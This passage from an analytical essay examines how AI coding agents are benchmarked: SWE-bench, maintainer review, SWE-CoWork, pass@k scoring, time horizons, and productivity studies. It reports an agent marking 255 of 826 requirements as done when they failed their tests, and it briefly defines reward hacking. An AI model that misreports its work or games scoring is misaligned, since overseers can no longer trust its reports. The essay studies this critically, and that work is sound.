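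The tasks in the original SWE-bench are also small, and better tests wouldn't change that. *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (2026) cites a median fix of about 15 lines in one file. Its own 43 tasks, from mature enterprise software, have a median of 1,465 changed lines across 15 files. A model that makes nearly all of the small fixes correctly may or may not be able to handle changes a hundred times as large.

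### Would a maintainer merge it?

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to find out how often they would accept patches that pass the tests. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues, and 265 of the patches had passed the hidden tests. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, the most recent being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes, as they would in their normal work, without knowing who or what had written it.

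Maintainers can be inconsistent or unusually picky when they review patches, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68 percent of these, so METR divided the AI acceptance rates by 0.68. For example, if maintainers would accept 34 percent of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 50 percent.

Even with this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Across all 95 issues, the models' average score was about 24 percentage points lower when based on maintainers' decisions than when based on the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was about 35 points.

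Some rejections were about style or the project's conventions. Others were more serious, because the patch broke other code or didn't fix the issue. The mix varied by model. Claude Opus 4 passed just slightly more reviews than its predecessor, but more of its failures were only about code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. GPT-5's code quality was considerably weaker than that of Anthropic's models.

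METR does not present this as a limit on what the models can do. Each agent got one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor would normally read the maintainer's comments and revise the patch. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems. However, METR made the comparison easier for the AI by telling maintainers to ignore the usual requirement that contributors supply tests. The study is also fairly old for this field, and newer models may do much better. METR found some sign that acceptance by maintainers was improving more slowly than test scores, but this mostly disappeared when it looked only at models that were the best available when released.

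A forecast that uses maintainers as judges needs a human baseline. Maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the patches that these same projects had already merged, so a target meant to describe human-level work, such as "maintainers will accept 95 percent of AI patches on first submission," may be one that no engineer could meet.

Some benchmarks are now designed to automate part of a maintainer's judgment. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) uses tasks from developers' recorded sessions with coding agents, and counts a change as a pass only if it passes its tests and meets a separate quality standard. This is cheaper than hiring maintainers, but someone still has to check that the automated standard agrees with what maintainers would decide.

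### Eight assignments out of 101

The SWE-bench tasks give an agent a written issue to work from. SWE-CoWork, the simulated software company in which the best agents finished fewer than 8 percent of their assignments, gives it much less to start with. KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (2026) describes the set-up. An agent receives a handoff note of about 200 words and has eight hours. The rest of the information it needs is spread across documents, old chats, a project board and its 26 simulated colleagues, of whom an average of six have something relevant. The assignments are also large, with a typical reference solution adding nearly 3,000 lines of code across 60 files.

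In *SWE-CoWork*, Lei, Xuan and colleagues (2026) scored the agents by the share of new tests that passed. They also counted an assignment as complete only if all its tests passed.

| Model | New tests passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9 percent | 8 of 101 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8 percent | 7 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1 percent | 1 of 101 |

A large gap between the two columns isn't surprising in itself. If each assignment had five or six independent parts, and an agent got each part right 63 percent of the time, the agent would complete 6 to 10 percent of assignments.

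The agents lost requirements at several stages. Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93 percent of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64 percent of the requirements that colleagues held. It never followed up in 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait. DeepSeek V4 Pro typically messaged nobody. Opus also failed to meet requirements it had already obtained, which accounted for 56 percent of the failed tests that the researchers could trace to a requirement.

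Opus also marked 826 requirements as done, but 255 of them failed their tests. If a company measured coverage by counting what its agents marked as done, almost a third of that count would be wrong.

One language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, plays all 26 colleagues, and it's unclear how closely the model resembles real ones. Real colleagues might volunteer a requirement, walk over when they notice the work going wrong, or forget what they agreed to last month.

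Benchmarks have used simulated colleagues since at least 2024, when *TheAgentCompany* put agents in an imaginary start-up where they could message model-played staff for missing information. Researchers have since become more cautious about the method. *UserSWE* (2026) uses simulated users but cites a paper whose title describes them as "unreliable proxies for human users". One possible check is whether tests with simulated users rank models in the same order as tests with real users. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which builds its simulated users from recorded sessions, compares its ranking of five models with one from real users. Agreement would be reassuring, but it wouldn't show that the success rates are realistic, and a percentage forecast depends on those rates.

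Lei et al. gave GPT-6 Astra the complete requirements at the start, so that it no longer had to get them from simulated colleagues. Its share of passed tests rose to nearly 79 percent, but it completed the same number of assignments as before. Unrealistic colleagues therefore can't be the main reason for the low completion rate.

It's odd that completion didn't rise at all. If the parts of an assignment were independent, an improvement from 63 to 79 percent should have raised completion from 8 percent to over a quarter. Most assignments must contain at least one test that the agent fails no matter what it knows. That test could cover the hardest part of the work, and Lei and colleagues blame agents' poor tracking of requirements through to the end. But the test could also be faulty. One bad test is enough to make an assignment impossible, since every test has to pass, and the SWE-bench audits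 found many bad tests. An audit of the assignments that agents nearly completed would help distinguish these explanations.

A more recent benchmark, *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026), gives a much higher figure. It consists of 56 simulated nine-hour workdays with 15 simulated colleagues, in which an agent has to complete every required duty and do nothing prohibited. Claude Fable 5.2 managed this on 69.6 percent of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon on 55.4 percent, but 13 of the 18 models stayed below 20 percent. The tasks are general office work, so the results provide little direct evidence about software. They do show that the best current agents can coordinate with simulated colleagues and complete all their duties, at least when the job doesn't also involve writing thousands of lines of code.

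### One try, several tries and every try

A success rate also depends on how many attempts the agent gets. Suppose an agent has a 60 percent chance of completing a task on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. There are three common ways to score it:

- On a single try, which researchers call pass@1, it scores 60 percent.
- If one success in five tries is enough (pass@5), it scores 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99 percent.
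- If all five tries have to succeed (written pass^5), it scores 0.6⁵, or 8 percent.

The same model could therefore look nearly perfect or nearly useless in a headline. To score 95 percent, an agent would need a 45 percent chance of success per try if one success in five tries is enough, but a 99 percent chance if it has to succeed on all five.

Real attempts aren't independent, because some tasks are easy for a given agent and others are beyond it. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, an agent always solves 50, never solves 30, and solves the other 20 half the time. It scores 60 percent on a single try, 69 percent if one success in five is enough, and 51 percent if all five must succeed. These scores are much closer together than they would be if attempts were independent. OpenAI's audit suggests that o3's results on SWE-bench Verified were closer to this pattern. If the 138 problems selected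 for the audit were the only ones that o3 didn't solve consistently, then it solved the other 362 almost every time.

Allowing several tries makes sense when answers can be checked quickly and reliably. An engineer who wants a program to run faster can have an agent write 50 versions, test them all and keep the fastest one that gives correct results. It makes less sense when a person has to read each attempt. A benchmark's hidden tests can identify the one good patch in five, but an engineer without those tests may pick a bad one. METR's results cast doubt even on choosing by passing tests. If each attempt independently had a 60 percent chance of being good, a perfect reviewer who stopped at the first good one would read 1.7 attempts on average.

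Requiring success every time suits work that nobody will check. For example, a company might have an agent make weekly updates to the outside code its products depend on. If the agent gets this right 60 percent of the time, somebody will have to fix a failed update about 20 times a year.

Benchmarks also differ on whether unfinished runs count as failures. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* gives each agent 45 minutes and calculates test and quality success rates only from runs that finish, listing timeouts separately. *PersonaCodeBench* counts everything except a recorded pass as zero. An agent that finishes 60 of 100 runs and succeeds on 45 would score 75 percent under the first rule and 45 percent under the second.

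*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how consistently models answer questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 questions in 136 groups of four, each with an original question and three close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try, and all five reached 100 percent when the scoring allowed several tries across a group. But they averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a group. The highest score on this measure was 92.4 percent, which *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra.

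Kelly and colleagues chose the original questions partly because at least one of five earlier models had got them wrong at least once in four tries, so the exam can't show how often models fail on easy questions in general. It also has little to do with programming, because 73 percent of the wrong answers came from misreading images and each question needs only a single reply. An agent fixing code takes many steps, which gives it more chances to go wrong but also lets it run tests and correct its mistakes. The fall from about 97 percent to 86 percent therefore can't be applied to coding agents, whose consistency has to be measured by running them several times on the same coding tasks.

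## How different are 90, 95 and 99 percent?

An AI system that completes 90 percent of 1,000 coding tasks fails on 100. At 95 percent it fails on 50, and at 99 percent on 10. Going from 90 to 95 percent halves the failures, and going from 95 to 99 percent removes four fifths of the rest, even though it adds only four points to the score.

People who deal with the failures will mostly notice how many there are. A team that gives an agent 1,000 tickets a month would have about five failures to fix every working day if the agent succeeds on 90 percent of them, but only one every two working days at 99 percent.

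### Odds

Odds express a success rate as the number of successes for each failure, or *p*/(1 − *p*). A 90 percent success rate is odds of 9 to 1, 95 percent is 19 to 1, and 99 percent is 99 to 1.

Researchers often plot progress on a log-odds scale, which uses the natural logarithm of the odds. A 50 percent success rate is 0 on this scale, 90 percent is 2.2, 95 percent is 2.9 and 99 percent is 4.6. The step from 95 to 99 percent is more than twice as long as the step from 90 to 95, and about as long as the step from 50 to 84.

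The log-odds scale is useful because percentages stop at 100. A plot of plain percentages has to flatten near the top even if the underlying progress hasn't slowed, while log-odds can keep rising forever. In the simplest model of progress, log-odds rise at a steady rate. Under that model, a system that took six months to get from 90 to 95 percent would need another 13 months to reach 99 percent and 19 more to reach 99.9 percent.

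Real progress may be slower or faster than this. The last few failures could be on the hardest tasks and so take longer to remove. They could also share one cause, such as a tool the agent can't access, and then a single fix would remove most of them at once. Extrapolating from 90 percent to 99 requires guessing which of these is closer to the truth.

### Long chains of steps

Small differences in the success rate per step grow when a task has many steps. Suppose an agent must get all 20 steps of a task right, and its chance of success on each step doesn't depend on the others. With 90 percent success per step, it completes the task 12 percent of the time (0.9²⁰). With 95 percent it completes the task 36 percent of the time, and with 99 percent, 82 percent of the time. To complete 95 percent of such tasks, it would need to get each step right 99.7 percent of the time.

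If a single failed step ruined the whole task, coding agents would barely work. Codex can make hundreds of tool calls on one task, and with 99 percent success per call, it would complete a 300-call task only about 5 percent of the time.

Agents do much better than that because they can fix many of their own mistakes. Suppose an agent gets 10 percent of steps wrong but notices and repairs nine tenths of those errors. Only 1 percent of steps then leave a lasting error, so the agent completes 82 percent of the 20-step tasks instead of 12 percent. If it repairs only half of its errors, it completes 36 percent. Noticing more mistakes can therefore help as much as making fewer.

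Agents can only repair errors they notice. A crash is hard to miss, but a wrong tax rate on an invoice may produce no error message. In SWE-CoWork, nearly a third of the requirements that Claude Opus 5.5 marked as done failed their tests. Errors can also affect later steps. An agent that misreads the request in its first step may do every later step perfectly and still build the wrong thing.

The success rate per step predicts the success rate per task poorly because of repair and these knock-on effects. It's better to measure success on whole tasks, separately for short and long ones, as time horizons do.

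### How many tasks it takes to verify a figure

How many tasks must an agent complete without a failure before an observer can trust it to succeed at least 95 percent of the time?

An agent with a true success rate of exactly 95 percent has a 4.8 percent chance of completing 59 randomly chosen tasks in a row (0.95⁵⁹). So 59 straight successes are enough to rule out a failure rate above 5 percent with 95 percent confidence. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 percent takes 299 straight successes. Dividing three by the failure rate gives a good approximation of these numbers, 60 and 300.

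With one failure, the number of tasks required rises to 93 for the 95 percent target and 473 for the 99 percent target. Even an agent that succeeds 99 percent of the time has a 45 percent chance of failing at least once in 59 tasks.

A sample of 299 one-hour tickets is manageable. But if the tasks take a person 40 hours each, the sample contains about six years of full-time work, and somebody has to judge all of it.

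The standard error of a benchmark score measures how much the score would typically vary between random samples of tasks. For a success rate *p* on *n* tasks, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). On 500 tasks, a score of 95 percent has a standard error of about one point, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 93 to 97 percent. On 101 tasks, the number in SWE-CoWork, the standard error is more than two points.

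The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 projects, so an agent that struggles with one project's conventions may fail many tasks for the same reason. In that case, the uncertainty is larger than the formula suggests.

A bigger sample doesn't correct for faulty tests. Suppose that 4 percent of a benchmark's items reject correct work. An agent that does every task correctly scores 96 percent, and one that does 99 percent of them correctly scores about 95. An agent that scores 99 percent must have passed at least three quarters of the faulty items, perhaps because it remembered the published fix or guessed what the test checked for.

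A four percent error rate is probably optimistic for existing benchmarks. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro was broken, although some of the broken tasks accept bad work rather than reject good work. Human judges don't solve the problem either. In METR's study, maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human-written patches that their own projects had already merged. Judges who disagree that often can't tell a 99 percent agent from a 95 percent one.

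### How much more work gets done?

Fewer failures matter partly because they let people get more done. The earlier calculation of how much output rises when AI does all the coding was an example of Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl introduced in 1967 for programs that run on several processors. The same reasoning applies to people working with AI, and Fred Brooks made a version of the argument about programming in 1986.

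Suppose a body of work takes one unit of human time without AI, and AI then does a share *p* of the hours at no cost. People still have to do the rest, which takes 1 − *p*. They finish the same work in 1 − *p* of the time, so the speed-up is at most:

1/(1 − *p*)

This gives 10 times at 90 percent, 20 times at 95 percent and 100 times at 99 percent. On these figures, going from 95 to 99 percent is a fivefold increase.

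The speed-up depends on the share of hours the AI covers. In the 1,000-ticket example, an AI that did 95 percent of the tickets covered only 32 percent of the hours, so the speed-up would be about 1.5 times, not 20 times.

It's also unrealistic to assume that the AI's share costs people nothing, since somebody usually checks the work. If checking takes a fraction *c* of the time that a person would have needed to do it, the speed-up becomes:

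1/((1 − *p*) + *c* × *p*)

| Share of hours done by AI | No checking | Checking takes a tenth of the original time | Checking takes a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 10 times | 5.3 times | 3.1 times |
| 95 percent | 20 times | 6.9 times | 3.5 times |
| 99 percent | 100 times | 9.2 times | 3.9 times |

If checking the AI's work takes a tenth of the original time, going from 95 to 99 percent increases output by a third, rather than multiplying it by five as it would with no checking. Even an AI that did everything could speed up the work by at most 10 times, because the checking would remain.

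However, people may decide to check less as the AI gets better. Suppose an agent attempts all 1,000 of a team's one-hour tasks. Checking takes six minutes per task, and redoing a failed one takes an hour. A failure that nobody catches takes five hours to fix later.

| Agent's success rate | Speed-up if people check everything | Speed-up if people check nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 5 times | 2 times |
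| 95 percent | 6.7 times | 4 times |
| 99 percent | 9.1 times | 20 times |

The figures for checking everything are slightly lower than in the previous table because people now also check the attempts that turn out to have failed. Checking everything takes 100 hours and saves four hours per failure, so it's worthwhile only if more than 25 of the 1,000 tasks fail. A team that knew its agent's success rate would stop checking at 97.5 percent. It would check a 95 percent agent's work and get a speed-up of 6.7 times, but with a 99 percent agent it would skip the checks and get a speed-up of 20 times.

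The step from 95 to 99 percent may matter most because it could let people stop checking all of an agent's work. Whether it does depends on how long an uncaught failure takes to fix. If it takes 50 hours, as it might in a payment system, checking everything is worthwhile until the agent succeeds about 99.8 percent of the time, so someone would still need to check all the work of a 99 percent agent.

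### Experienced developers with and without AI

Speed-ups of 5 or 10 times are far larger than anything experiments have found, and the best-known experiment found a slowdown. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years and paid them $150 an hour. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours on average. METR then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task, with equal probability. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, along with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

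The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to cut their time by 24 percent and afterward believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39 percent reduction and machine learning researchers 38 percent.

Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, including unreliable output. Developers accepted less than 44 percent of what the AI generated, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Screen recordings showed that they spent 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning AI output. The projects were also large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers knew a lot about them that nobody had written down.

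This could slow developers down. Suppose a developer tries AI on every task, can use 44 percent of the results and has to redo the rest by hand. The developer saves time only if prompting, waiting and reading take less than 44 percent of the time the tasks would take by hand.

The trial doesn't show that AI slowed down developers in general, even in early 2025. Becker and colleagues point out that their results are compatible with large speed-ups on small new projects or unfamiliar code. The models they tested are also very old by now. The more lasting finding is probably that people who had used AI for hours on their own work misjudged its effect by about 40 percentage points, and thought it had sped them up when it had slowed them down. That is a good reason to be wary of companies' estimates of their own speed-ups.

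METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first. They submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 codebases. In a February update, METR (2026) reported that with AI, tasks took the returning developers 18 percent less time (confidence interval 38 percent less to 9 percent more) and the new recruits 4 percent less (15 percent less to 9 percent more). These results point toward a speed-up, unlike those of the first trial, but both intervals include no effect.

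METR doesn't trust these figures, mainly because the developers and tasks that would have shown the largest speed-ups were often missing. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers. Of those who joined, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Another didn't finish any of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

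Agents also made it harder to measure time. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, so it wasn't clear how many hours to count for each task.

METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the raw figures. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to estimate how much larger by filling in the missing tasks and developers with deliberately generous assumptions. It gets a speed-up of about 20 percent, which its author stresses is not a best guess. METR is considering shorter trials with better pay, and trials that assign each developer to work either always or never with AI. But as AI gets more useful, it will be harder to find good developers who agree to go without it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models make developers materially faster, but that this kind of trial can no longer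 measure by how much.

Other methods give larger estimates. In a survey METR (2026) ran between February and April, 349 technical workers reported a median threefold increase in speed from AI, but only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work. The difference probably comes partly from low-value work they would have skipped without AI. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial.

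METR (2026) separately analyzed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its staff and estimated time savings of 1.5 to 13 times on the tasks where they used the agent. Even the top of that range could mean only a modest overall gain. By Amdahl's formula, someone who becomes 13 times as fast at a third of their work, and takes as long as before on the rest, is only 1.4 times as fast overall.

Some engineers seem to be getting much larger speed-ups. Epoch AI had language models estimate how long the merged work of 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public Codex code would have taken without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8 percent of the days on which someone contributed had more than 24 hours' worth of work by this estimate, up from 2 percent a year earlier. Epoch AI treats its estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built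 it differently. These contributors are developing a coding agent, so they may well be better at using one than almost anyone else.

### More code and slightly more software

Even if every developer becomes faster, a company may not produce much more software. The most detailed evidence comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026), which uses records from Jellyfish, a company that helps businesses track their engineering work. The August version covers 718 firms and about 300 million events, such as code changes, Jira updates and meetings, from January 2021 to March 2026.

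The firms adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare changes at firms that had just adopted them with changes over the same months at firms that hadn't. This method, called staggered difference-in-differences, works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in similar ways. Chen and Stratton find this plausible because the timing of adoption depends heavily on how long legal approval, security checks and pilots take. The assumption would fail if, for example, firms tended to buy agents just as they were about to expand.

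Older AI assistants, which mostly suggest code as a developer types, had small effects. Agents had much larger effects, at least on the amount of code. To measure how much of that code turned into finished work, Chen and Stratton counted resolved Jira issues, which generally close when the code goes live. The August version found no clear increase in resolved issues and could rule out a rise of more than 12 percent.

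The paper's figures suggest that the extra code was held up in review. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026), which reproduces part of an Ars Technica report, says the time from submitting a pull request to merging it rose by 49 percent. Reviewers asked for changes to nearly twice as large a share of pull requests. Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026) describes a new version that Chen and Stratton released on 14 November, with data up to August 2026.

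| Change after a firm adopts agents | August version (718 firms) | November version (655 firms) |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30 percent | +44 percent |
| Pull requests | +23 percent | +35.7 percent |
| Review comments per pull request | +35 percent | +38.6 percent |
| Time in review | +49 percent | +56.1 percent |
| Jira issues resolved | No clear change | +13.7 percent (borderline) |

The two review times aren't quite comparable, because the November figure ends at approval instead of at the merge. Still, the overall pattern is the same in both versions. The new estimate for resolved issues is slightly above the top of the August version's range of estimates. Agents may have improved in the extra five months, or the firms may have learned to use them better, but the set of firms also changed, and a borderline result could be partly noise.

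If total hours worked stayed the same, 13.7 percent more output means that each piece of finished work took about 12 percent less time. If an AI did 90 percent of the hours, and checking its work took a tenth of the time those hours used to take, output would rise by more than 400 percent, far more than the typical firm has gained. But the 13.7 percent figure is an average across whole firms, including developers who hardly use agents, so it is weak evidence of what a team that relies on agents can achieve.

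To check whether Jira issues now represent more work than they used to, Chen and Stratton predicted how long each issue would take an engineer, and the average didn't change. They also found no clear effect on employment, and the August version ruled out a fall of more than 2.9 percent in the firms' total headcount. Within engineering, the November version estimates that the labor going into coding fell by 22.7 percent while the labor going into review rose by 43.4 percent. Checking seems to have taken up much of the time that agents saved.

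A second large study found an even wider gap. IT Brew reports that researchers at MIT and the Wharton School studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and found that agents that work alongside a developer raised lines written by 741 percent, pull requests by 65 percent and software releases by 20 percent. The effects are probably larger than Chen and Stratton's because this study looked at people who used the tools, not at everyone in a firm that had bought them.

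*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), a blog post about the GitHub study, interprets the study's results using Amdahl's law. It highlights an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI-generated code and human review. The higher the elasticity, the more easily extra code can make up for a shortage of review. At zero, the two are needed in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and pairs of wheels. If code and review start out equally important and people do no extra reviewing, then with an elasticity of 0.25, doubling the amount of code raises output by 21 percent, and unlimited code raises it by only 26 percent.

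Companies can make the problem worse by setting targets for code output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized company that committed in mid-2025 to doubling merged pull requests per engineer. Human reviewers couldn't keep up. Merged pull requests are also a doubtful target because, as Becker and colleagues point out, engineers can raise the number by splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

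### Could agents take over the reviewing?

These limits all depend on people continuing to do the checking. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that they should stop. Companies have relied on human review since the 1970s, but Monperrus thinks agents can now serve all its purposes more cheaply and at much higher volume. In this view, letting agents write code while people remain mandatory reviewers is a dead end, because the reviewers can't keep up and don't provide meaningful assurance.

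Woodruff reports on a simulation of the next five years in Chen and Stratton's November version. If people keep reviewing at today's pace, software output rises by 57.8 percent by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding, output rises by 341.4 percent, to about 4.4 times its current level. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that the GitHub study's researchers also expect AI to ease the human bottlenecks as it improves.

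An imperfect reviewing agent could raise the share of shipped changes that are good from 95 to 99 percent. Suppose one agent completes 95 percent of 1,000 tasks, and a second agent catches 40 of the 50 failures without rejecting any good work. The team then ships 960 changes, of which 950, or about 99 percent, are good.

This works less well if both agents miss the same things. If the agent writing the code misses a requirement because it lacks the information, the reviewing agent may miss it too, especially if both use the same model. If the reviewer misses half of the 50 failures for this reason and catches four fifths of the others, 30 bad changes get through, and the share of good changes rises only to about 97 percent. Human reviewers often do know about such requirements. Woodruff notes that people already familiar with the code did 82.8 percent of the reviews in Chen and Stratton's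 data. An agent could find some of these requirements by reading a project's whole history before each review, but only those that someone wrote down.

Monperrus's claim that human review provides no meaningful assurance also seems too strong. In the November data, bug reports per developer didn't change significantly after firms adopted agents, even though developers were producing a lot more code. Reviewers were also sending far more of it back. They were probably catching many of the agents' mistakes, although bug reports don't capture every failure customers experience.

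Many companies have adopted AI code review without waiting for better evidence. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 47 percent said their organizations rely on coding agents to review code those agents wrote. Only 14 percent had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. The survey's sponsor sells AI code review, so it benefits if review looks like a problem that a product could solve. In the August version of Chen and Stratton's data, AI wrote 23.3 percent of review comments, even though about 80 percent of firms used it for review in some form. Most firms seem to be adding AI to human review rather than replacing human reviewers.

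Woodruff worries that pressure to speed up review will lead companies to approve more changes without anyone understanding them. On a chart of approval times, that would look like a real improvement, and the damage might not show up for months. Companies could test for this by randomly choosing some changes for agents alone to approve, then comparing how often those changes and the rest later cause problems. Without random choice, the comparison would probably make the agents look better than they are, since most teams would start by giving them the safest changes.

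## Are time horizons a better target than percentages?

A percentage doesn't show how long or difficult the tasks are unless the forecaster also describes them. A time horizon includes difficulty because it is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which an AI system succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50 percent. METR introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. A forecaster can predict, for example, "a 50 percent time horizon of one month by the end of 2027".

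A time-horizon forecast is easier to check than "95 percent of coding", because METR has a defined set of tasks and a published method. Horizons also have no ceiling, unlike percentages. But a horizon doesn't measure how much of engineers' work an AI system can do, which depends on how long engineers' tasks are and how closely they resemble METR's.

### How METR measures a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which has four steps:

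1. METR assembles tasks with clear instructions and a program that scores the result. Most come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. Skilled people, with about five years of relevant experience on average, do the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours.
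3. An agent attempts each task six times. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, which means getting a passing score without really doing the work.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent, or 80 percent for a stricter version.

The curve is logistic. If *p* is the agent's success rate on tasks of length *t*, then:

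log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂(*t*)

The left side is the log-odds of success. Each time the task length doubles, the log-odds fall by *β*. A more capable agent has a higher *α*, which moves the curve toward longer tasks. The log-odds are zero at a 50 percent success rate, so the 50 percent horizon is 2 to the power *α*/*β*.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours. People often misread it as the time an agent can work alone, but agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The horizon also doesn't mean that the agent has an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

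METR also counts work as a single task only if it is coherent and people couldn't easily divide it, so a thousand one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. If Cotra is right that many big software projects are bundles of shorter tasks, agents may be able to do a year's work long before they have a one-year horizon.

### Horizons of up to 27 hours

By spring 2026, METR's suite had too few long tasks to measure the best models reliably. The suite METR (2026) released in January had 228 tasks, only 31 of which took people eight hours or longer. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but Cotra notes that the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

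Kinniment and colleagues used new, harder tasks for their November update. On the tasks with checkable answers, the best public models have horizons of up to 27 hours. METR estimates that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. On its coding and optimization tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

Models did worse on the more open-ended tasks in the update. For example, Newsroom America reports that they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that AI companies rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. This works best when a program can check the result, as it often can in coding and mathematics. Models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, but the 27-hour figure doesn't apply to those tasks.

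Extrapolating the trend gives dates for longer horizons. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), the trend in METR's original study implied that AI would reach month-long tasks between 2027 and 2031. The table below starts from a 27-hour horizon in November 2026 and compares the original seven-month doubling time with the latest one.

| 50 percent horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
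|---|---|---|
| One workweek (40 hours) | January 2027 | March 2027 |
| One work month (167 hours) | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| One work year (2,000 hours) | October 2028 | July 2030 |

The choice of doubling time hardly changes the forecast date for a workweek-long horizon, but it moves the date for a work-year horizon by 21 months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January suite, put recent growth at about ten times a year, up from three times a year before 2024. Its author expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computing power. A doubling time of 3.6 months still means growth of ten times a year, so the slowdown doesn't seem to have started.

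Past data can't determine which curve to extrapolate. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable statistical models to the January data. All four fit about equally well and give similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differ greatly.

### Higher reliability, shorter tasks

An agent that succeeds half the time on 27-hour tasks can do only much shorter ones reliably. The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a simple model of how much shorter. It treats an agent as having the same chance of failing in each hour of a task, however long the task is. The 50 percent horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. If the horizon is *h*, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is:

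0.5^(*t*/*h*)

With a 27-hour horizon, the agent completes 54-hour tasks 25 percent of the time and 13.5-hour tasks 71 percent of the time. It reaches 95 percent only on tasks of about two hours or less.

METR's measured 80 percent horizons have been much shorter than a constant failure rate implies. For GPT-5, a constant rate would give an 80 percent horizon of 44 minutes, but *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's figure as 25 minutes. The gap was wider for Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizons METR first estimated at 14.5 hours at 50 percent and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80 percent. A constant rate would give 4 hours 40 minutes at 80 percent.

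The model probably fails because tasks of the same length differ so much in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 100 hours on half of its tasks and five hours on the other half. Its overall 50 percent horizon is about 16 hours, and its 80 percent horizon is 3.4 hours. The ratio is nearly 5, rather than the roughly 3 that a single failure rate would give, because the hard half causes failures even when the tasks are short.

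This table shows what a 27-hour horizon implies at higher reliability under three assumptions. The last two columns use METR's logistic formula, with the slope set to match the two horizons measured for each model.

| Success rate | Constant failure rate | GPT-5's slope | Claude Opus 4.6's slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 27 hours | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80 percent | 8.7 hours | 4.9 hours | 2 hours |
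| 95 percent | 2 hours | 44 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 99 percent | 23 minutes | 6 minutes | 16 seconds |

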